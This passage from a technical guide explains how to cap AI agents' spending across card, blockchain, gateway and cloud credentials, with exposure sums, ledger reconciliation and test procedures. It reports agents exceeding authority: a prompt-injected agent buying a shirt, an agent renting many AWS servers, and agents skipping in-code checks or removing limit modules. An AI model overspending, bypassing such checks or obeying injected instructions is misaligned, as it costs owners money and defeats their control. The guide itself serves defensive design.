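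A gateway can count model spending before the provider sends an invoice. Cloudflare's gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and adds it to a running total. The total covers only requests that pass through the gateway, so an agent with its own key for the model provider could spend money that the total doesn't include. Cloudflare also lets the owner switch requests to another model at the limit instead of blocking them. This keeps people working, but the agent keeps spending past the limit unless the second model is free.

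### One budget on several rails

Limits on separate rails add up, as in the earlier example where three $100 limits allowed $300. Usage that a model provider bills later adds to the agent's spending, but neither the card issuer nor the blockchain has a record of it as it accumulates.

Default limits can hide the same effect. Stripe's $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so an agent that uses five providers can spend $500 a month. Within a single company, a second limit can solve the problem. OpenAI applies a ChatGPT Enterprise customer's user limits and workspace cap independently, so raising one employee's limit doesn't raise the cap on the company's total. Nobody can apply such a cap across an issuer, a blockchain and a cloud provider unless the owner sets up a ledger that covers all three.

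The ledger has to avoid counting the same cost twice. If the agent uses $50 of model calls in March and the provider charges the card in April, the ledger will receive a record of each, and adding them gives $100. Counting only the card payment gives the right total, but too late to stop an agent stuck in a loop. The ledger should therefore count usage when it happens and match the later charge to it. Likewise, a $50 purchase of prepaid credit and the calls that use it up should count as one expense.

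Zhang and colleagues suggest a shared record that every stage of a payment adds to and nobody can delete from. It would list, in order, what the agent intended to buy, the decision to allow the payment, a reference to the settlement, and evidence of what the seller delivered. The record could be used to total spending across rails. It could also settle the dispute over the shirt, because it would show the charge next to the instruction. The idea is a proposed direction for research and has no results yet.

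A record this complete is also sensitive because it shows which companies the owner deals with and when. Zhang and colleagues warn that others could infer an agent's strategy from it. Luitel would make task references short-lived and show them only to the companies involved in the task, since even a random number can link a person's activity across services. But a company that deletes its references quickly may have no evidence to offer if the customer disputes a charge three months later.

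### What the AI AGENT Act and NIST would require

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act, S. 5051), deals with some of these problems. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on July 21, 2026. Much of the bill concerns competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents that their users have authorized, on the same terms as the users themselves. In exchange, companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their agents would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and record their actions in real time.

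Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, published in June 2026, has more detail, although the introduced text may differ. The draft would bar an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission, and no contract could waive the agent's duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards for permissions that are limited in scope and that a user can revoke in real time. The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million monthly US customers, so the research agent's data supplier would probably fall outside it.

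Buying the shirt would breach the duty to follow the user's directions, but the draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, and a single purchase isn't one. Luitel adds that the introduced bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the charge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. None of the duties the firm describes is a spending limit at the payment rail. The bill was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

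NIST has started its own work but hasn't set any requirements. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it could convey what it intends to do, how to connect its actions to a person's approval, and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. These questions fit the shirt case well. NIST plans to build an example system in its laboratories with commercial products and to publish a voluntary practice guide.

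The paper considers OAuth as a standard for the project, so the guide could show how to give an agent a narrower token than the one used to buy the shirt. But Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside organizations, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a consumer's agent at a retailer's checkout, for possible later work. NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received and, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

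## Combining both kinds of limit and sizing them

An owner can put a check in the agent's code and also set a limit at the payment rail. The table shows how each kind of limit handles the research agent, with limits of $5 per payment and $100 per day.

| Limit | Buggy agent | Looping agent | Non-cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative check | Stops the $250 payment if the code asks first and the bug isn't in the check. Mistakes of $5 or less get through. | Stops the fifty-first call if it reserves each amount first. A late check lets extra calls through. | Stops nothing once the agent skips it. Anything the agent's credentials can pay gets through. |
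| Gateway or signer | Stops the $250 payment if it checks the amount it sends or signs. Mistakes within the cap get through. | Stops the fifty-first call if it keeps one total for all requests. Fifty useless calls get through. | Stops payments outside its rules if the agent has no other credential and can't edit the rules. Bad payments within the rules get through. |
| Card limit | The issuer declines $250 if the card has a cap per payment. Later tips and fees can exceed the cap. | Stops the loop near $100. Late totals can let some more through. | Applies to every approval request. Charges without approval, and payments with other cards, get through. |
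| Blockchain limit | The account reverts the $250 payment if its program has a cap per payment. Mistakes within the cap get through and are final. | Reverts the fifty-first call. Fees for failed attempts, and another $100 after the reset, get through. | Reverts payments outside the session key's rules if the agent lacks the owner's key. Bad payments within the rules get through. |

Only the check that relies on the agent's cooperation fails completely when the agent doesn't cooperate. The other limits hold if the agent has no other way to pay, so the owner needs to know every credential the agent can reach.

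### The exposure rule

When an agent obeys its checks, every payment has to pass all of them, so the tightest limit applies. The research agent has a $20 task limit in its code and a $100 daily limit on its card, so it stops at $20.

This assumes that a payment must satisfy every limit at once. Stripe applies the most restrictive of a card's overlapping limits. Lango's experimental software for agents with blockchain accounts, documented in *Smart Accounts*, takes the smaller value of each limit when it merges two policies. AESP is an exception, since a payment there needs to satisfy only one policy. Wang chose this so that an owner can grant separate permissions for separate vendors.

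For an agent that doesn't obey, the limits in its own code count for nothing and the other ceilings add up. The worst loss is

E = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ + U

Each C is the ceiling on one credential the agent can reach, and something outside the agent must enforce it. U is the usage that providers bill later.

Suppose the research agent has a $20 task limit in its code, a card with a $100 daily limit, a second wallet holding $150 and a cloud account with no cap:

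| Item | Ceiling enforced outside the agent | Adds to the worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task limit in code | None | $0 |
| Card | $100 a day | $100 |
| Second wallet | Its $150 balance | $150 |
| Cloud account | None | No bound |

The first three add up to $250, but the cloud account leaves the total unbounded. Even without the cloud account, an owner who considered only the $20 limit would underestimate the maximum spending by a factor of twelve.

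The $250 also assumes that the owner notices before the card's daily limit resets. If the agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. UTC on Friday and the owner returns at 6 a.m. UTC on Monday, a limit that resets at midnight UTC allows four days' worth of spending. The card then adds $400, for a total of $550.

Adding up the limits on each credential overstates the possible loss when two credentials can reach the same money. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) measures the damage from a compromised credential as the total value of everything it reaches, directly or through other credentials. Its exact measure counts something only once if two compromised credentials both reach it. If the research agent's card draws its money from the $150 wallet, the two together can lose at most $150, even though their limits add up to $250. By the same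 reasoning, the possible loss from a login that can create new cards includes the loss from every card it can create.

Giving each sub-agent separate credentials reduces the loss each one can cause. *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows that if every delegation narrows both permissions and budget, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the permissions and budget at that position in the chain allow. A sub-agent with its own $10 wallet can lose at most $10, provided it can't read its parent's card number.

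Some credentials let an agent lose more money than it ever pays out. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems in which language models trade options, and 13 could incur unlimited losses because one tool call can sell an option that nothing in the account covers. A cap on payments wouldn't stop the sale, since it brings money in. Two of the systems, tasty-agent and schwab-mcp, don't check for cover, so the agent can do whatever the customer's brokerage account permits. In such a case, the owner has to restrict the account itself.

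A signer can also limit the loss on a trade instead of the amount traded. The signer in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) estimates how much value a transaction would give away. It allows a loss of up to a set percentage of the amount traded plus a small fixed sum, and deducts each loss from a session budget. With a limit of 1% plus $1, a $1,000 trade could lose up to $11. A manipulated agent could repeat that trade, but a $50 session budget would stop it after four such losses. The method needs reliable prices and suits trading better than shopping, where the whole price leaves the account.

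### A ceiling for the cloud account

An uncapped cloud account can make up most of the sum even without an attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers and then duplicated the setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network's community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

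AWS's own budget controls would probably have acted too late, because they rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old. But AWS records when a server starts within minutes. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on new servers, a separate account for each agent's work, and rules in that account that block large servers and any models the agent doesn't need.

The owner needs to limit the number of servers as well as deny large ones, because a looping agent can rent many small ones. If the account allows at most two servers at 50 cents an hour each and no other paid service, the agent can spend up to $24 a day there. The most the research agent can lose in one day is then $274, where before there was no maximum.

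Google offers something closer to a spending limit, but it covers only part of an account. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month, and only four services are eligible. Rented servers aren't among them, so a $50 cap on model calls doesn't limit what an agent spends on servers. The cap takes effect after a delay, and the customer pays for any spending above it. If somebody lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so the agent's login shouldn't include permission to manage caps.

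### The gap between the inner and the outer limit

In the combined design, the agent's code or an authorizer checks a tighter inner limit, and the signer or the rail enforces a looser outer limit as a backstop. The agent should normally reach the inner limit first, because that check can return the reason for a refusal and suggest a cheaper purchase.

The outer limit has to satisfy two conditions:

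ordinary spending + slack ≤ outer limit ≤ acceptable loss − overshoot

Ordinary spending is the most the agent should spend in the outer limit's period if it stays within every inner limit. Slack covers amounts that the rail counts but the inner ledger doesn't, such as fees. Overshoot is the amount that can be spent beyond the outer limit before that limit takes effect.

Suppose the research agent does four tasks a day at up to $20 each, and the owner adds $8 of slack. The card's daily limit should then be at least $88. If the owner could accept losing $120 through the card, and late card totals can let spending exceed the limit by about $20, the limit should be no more than $100.

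A fifth task a day would raise the lower end to $108, so no limit would satisfy both conditions. The owner would have to accept a larger loss, reduce the task limit, or remove the overshoot by using a server that keeps its own total to answer card requests. If the limit were exactly $100 for five $20 tasks, a single unexpected fee would stop the fifth task midway.

Stopping a task midway is expensive because the agent has already spent most of the money. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 24 multi-step tasks with the model Mistral Small 4 under a fixed cap of 10 cents in model costs. The agent completed 13 tasks, and the cap cut off nine. When the budget could rise from 10 cents to 13 and then 16 cents, the agent completed 22 tasks and the budget cut off none.

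The staged budget cost an average of 11.3 cents per attempt, against 9.9 for the fixed cap. But if those averages hold for all 24 tasks, the staged budget cost less per completed task, about 12 cents against 18. The researchers tested the two budgets on only one model, with sums of a few cents, so an owner shouldn't copy the amounts. The results do suggest that a cap close to the normal cost of a task can waste more money than it saves.

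The budget rose only after a program outside the model had verified a milestone. For the research agent, the task budget could rise from $20 to $25 once a program confirms that the first dataset has arrived and isn't empty. The outer limit then has to leave room for $25 tasks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also recommend letting users tighten, but never loosen, limits set at a higher level.

A gap that is too wide does harm only when something goes wrong, so an owner can overlook it for months. Stripe's default limit of $500 a day is about six times what the research agent needs. Stripe also blocks any single charge above $10,000, but that cap is too high to help much here.

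Bridge, which issues cards that spend from blockchain wallets, has an outer limit of this kind. According to Bridge's *Additional card features*, the card's limits apply first, followed by an allowance on the blockchain. Bridge recommends setting a high allowance and putting the detailed rules on the card, which avoids accidental refusals. But if somebody misconfigures the card's rules, only the allowance and the wallet's balance limit the loss, so the owner should choose an allowance they can afford to lose.

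### When the two ledgers disagree

A system with two limits usually keeps two running totals, one in the authorizer's ledger and one at the rail. These totals diverge even when every component works as designed.

Refunds are a common cause. Suppose the research agent has spent $98 by card, and the supplier refunds $10 for five empty files. The authorizer records $88 spent and has $12 left. But some issuers don't subtract refunds. Highnote, a card-issuing platform, doesn't subtract refunds or reversals from the total for a spending limit. Such an issuer would still count $98, so the authorizer would approve the next $5 payment and the issuer would decline it.

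It can also be hard to tell which purchase a refund belongs to. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* calls linking the two "an inexact science" and warns that Stripe may connect a refund to an unrelated payment or to none. An authorizer that credits refunds automatically could return the money to the wrong task. It is safer not to add refunds back to the day's budget and to let the limit reset as usual.

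Fees and discounts create smaller differences. A blockchain fee reduces the wallet's balance, but an authorizer that records only the price doesn't count it. Google Cloud generally calculates its caps from list prices before discounts, so a cap can trigger before the bill reaches it.

Failed payments can make the authorizer's total too high. When a model call fails, the library in *Token Budgets* counts the whole reservation as spent, even if the provider charged less or nothing. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) found that x402 payments can pass verification and then fail at settlement, so a ledger that counts payments at verification may include money that never moved. With Bridge's cards, the notice of an approved charge can also arrive before the blockchain confirms the transfer.

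The rail's settled record should be trusted over the authorizer's for how much money has moved, because it shows the amount the owner pays. The authorizer's record is better evidence of what a payment was for, since the rail never received the task. Neither record is enough to decide whether the agent may spend more.

For that decision, the authorizer should match the two records payment by payment and count everything that appears in either one. The higher of the two totals can be too low. Suppose both records contain the same $90 of purchases. The authorizer also has an open $5 reservation, for a total of $95, and the card shows a $3 charge that the authorizer never received, for a total of $93. The agent has committed $98, more than either total.

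Open reservations may have to stay in the count for weeks, because hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect payment up to 31 days after approval. A charge with no matching reservation needs attention the same day. It may be a harmless fee, or it may mean the agent paid without asking, so the owner should suspend the credential until someone explains the charge.

The two sets of limits can also stop matching. Lango compares the limits in its software with those in the blockchain account and reports any difference. It can also copy them in either direction, but if it copies from the software to the account, anybody who can edit the software's policy and trigger the copy could raise both. Lango also offers agents a tool that removes modules from the account, including the spending limit. Lango marks the tool as dangerous, and a purchasing agent shouldn't have it.

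### Hard limits near the wallet and judgment above them

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a hybrid design as the most credible for regulated finance. Hard constraints (spending caps, permitted assets, approved recipients, time windows and the right to revoke a key) go as close to the wallet as possible. Rules that need interpretation stay off the blockchain. These include rules about what the owner meant by an instruction, whether an approved recipient is appropriate, and when to involve a person.

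On-chain and off-chain enforcement each partly make up for the other's drawbacks. On-chain limits are easy to inspect and hard to evade, but they can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's internal policy. An off-chain engine can keep its rules private and record which version it applied. Its judgments about meaning are less certain, so the chapter recommends setting confidence thresholds, signing logs and referring doubtful cases to a person.

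For the research agent, the account would limit spending to $5 per payment and $100 per day, allow payments only to the supplier's address, and enforce an expiry date. The authorizer would apply the $20 task limit and check whether the dataset fits the task and whether a colleague has already bought it. If the authorizer makes a mistake, or the agent skips it, the account still limits the loss to $100 a day, all of it paid to the supplier.

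*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* describes a similar division in a 2026 deployment that traded with real money. Users' preferences went into the prompt, where the model could misread them. The trading software enforced the maximum trade size and permitted token pairs. The agent's role on the blockchain let it submit trades but not withdraw money, change settings or transfer ownership. The paper reports that 99.9% of valid transactions settled, but this figure excludes proposals that the policy checks rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the model stayed within its limits.

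*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) ranks designs in much the same order. An agent with an unrestricted key ranks lowest, one with on-chain limits ranks higher, and one that adds an off-chain policy check and a simulation before every signature ranks above both. The paper rates this last design as low risk if an attacker compromises only one component. That rating is a judgment about architecture, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound because an attacker who takes over the policy check is still limited by the caps in the account.

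Bridge warns in its older documentation that asking the owner's server for approval during a card payment adds delay and may lead to more timeouts and declined payments. An owner can avoid the time pressure by running the contextual check before the agent starts to pay. The check then depends on the agent's cooperation, which is acceptable when the hard limit behind it is small enough.

### When one layer is enough

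A second layer takes work to build, audit and reconcile, and sometimes the possible loss is too small to justify it. Algodev Studio's *On-chain policy vs off-chain guards (AlgoKit)* argues that off-chain checks and audit logs are a simpler and cheaper way to enforce most agents' spending limits. The company's own product works this way, but the company plans to reconsider if payment volume or compliance rules justify writing smart contracts.

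The argument is convincing when the exposure rule gives a small number. If an agent's only credential is a wallet with $10 in it, a custom contract would cost far more than the agent could lose, and a check in the agent's code can control how the agent spends the $10. The argument no longer applies if the wallet refills automatically, because the agent could then lose as much as the refills allow.

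One layer is also enough when the agent has no payment credential. If the research agent only prepares an order and a person pays, a check in its code saves the person from reviewing fifty identical orders. If the check fails, it wastes the person's time, not money. The owner still has to count the cost of the agent's model calls and any cloud services it can start.

### Tests for the operator

An operator can find most gaps by running three tests on a test account or with very small sums. For example, the operator can lower the limit to $1 for the test and pay a recipient they control.

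To test the payment rail's limit, the operator first makes a 50-cent payment to confirm that the credential works, since an empty wallet would also refuse a payment over the limit. The operator then deletes the call to the spending check from the agent's code and tries to pay $2. The payment should fail, and the log should show which component refused it. If the owner forgot to set a limit on a card, the $2 charge will go through. The operator should repeat the test for every credential in the exposure sum, then try to raise the limit with the agent's login.

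The test is worth repeating after each settings change. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found that one command-line option turns off schwab-mcp's human approval step, so a deployment that passed the test earlier may fail it once that option is set.

To test parallel payments, the operator starts three payments of 60 cents at the same moment with $1 left in the budget. Exactly one should succeed. A race condition may appear only occasionally, so a hundred runs are better than one. The test should also delay settlement. The gateway that Uddin and colleagues built calculates the day's spending from settled or used payments, so it could miss approved payments that are still under way. If the owner wants one limit for several rails, the operator should also start a card payment and a wallet payment at the same time.

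To test what happens when the authorizer is unreachable, the operator blocks the agent's connection to it and tries to pay. The payment should fail, unless the owner has set aside an allowance for outages. If the authorizer is a server that answers card requests, the operator should also delay its reply past the two-second limit in Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* to see which timeout setting the owner chose.

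The operator should also cut the connection just after a payment goes out, before the agent can report it. *Agent libOS* points out that a failure in the accounting can't undo a payment that has already happened. When the connection returns, the reservation should still be in the ledger and a retry shouldn't pay again.
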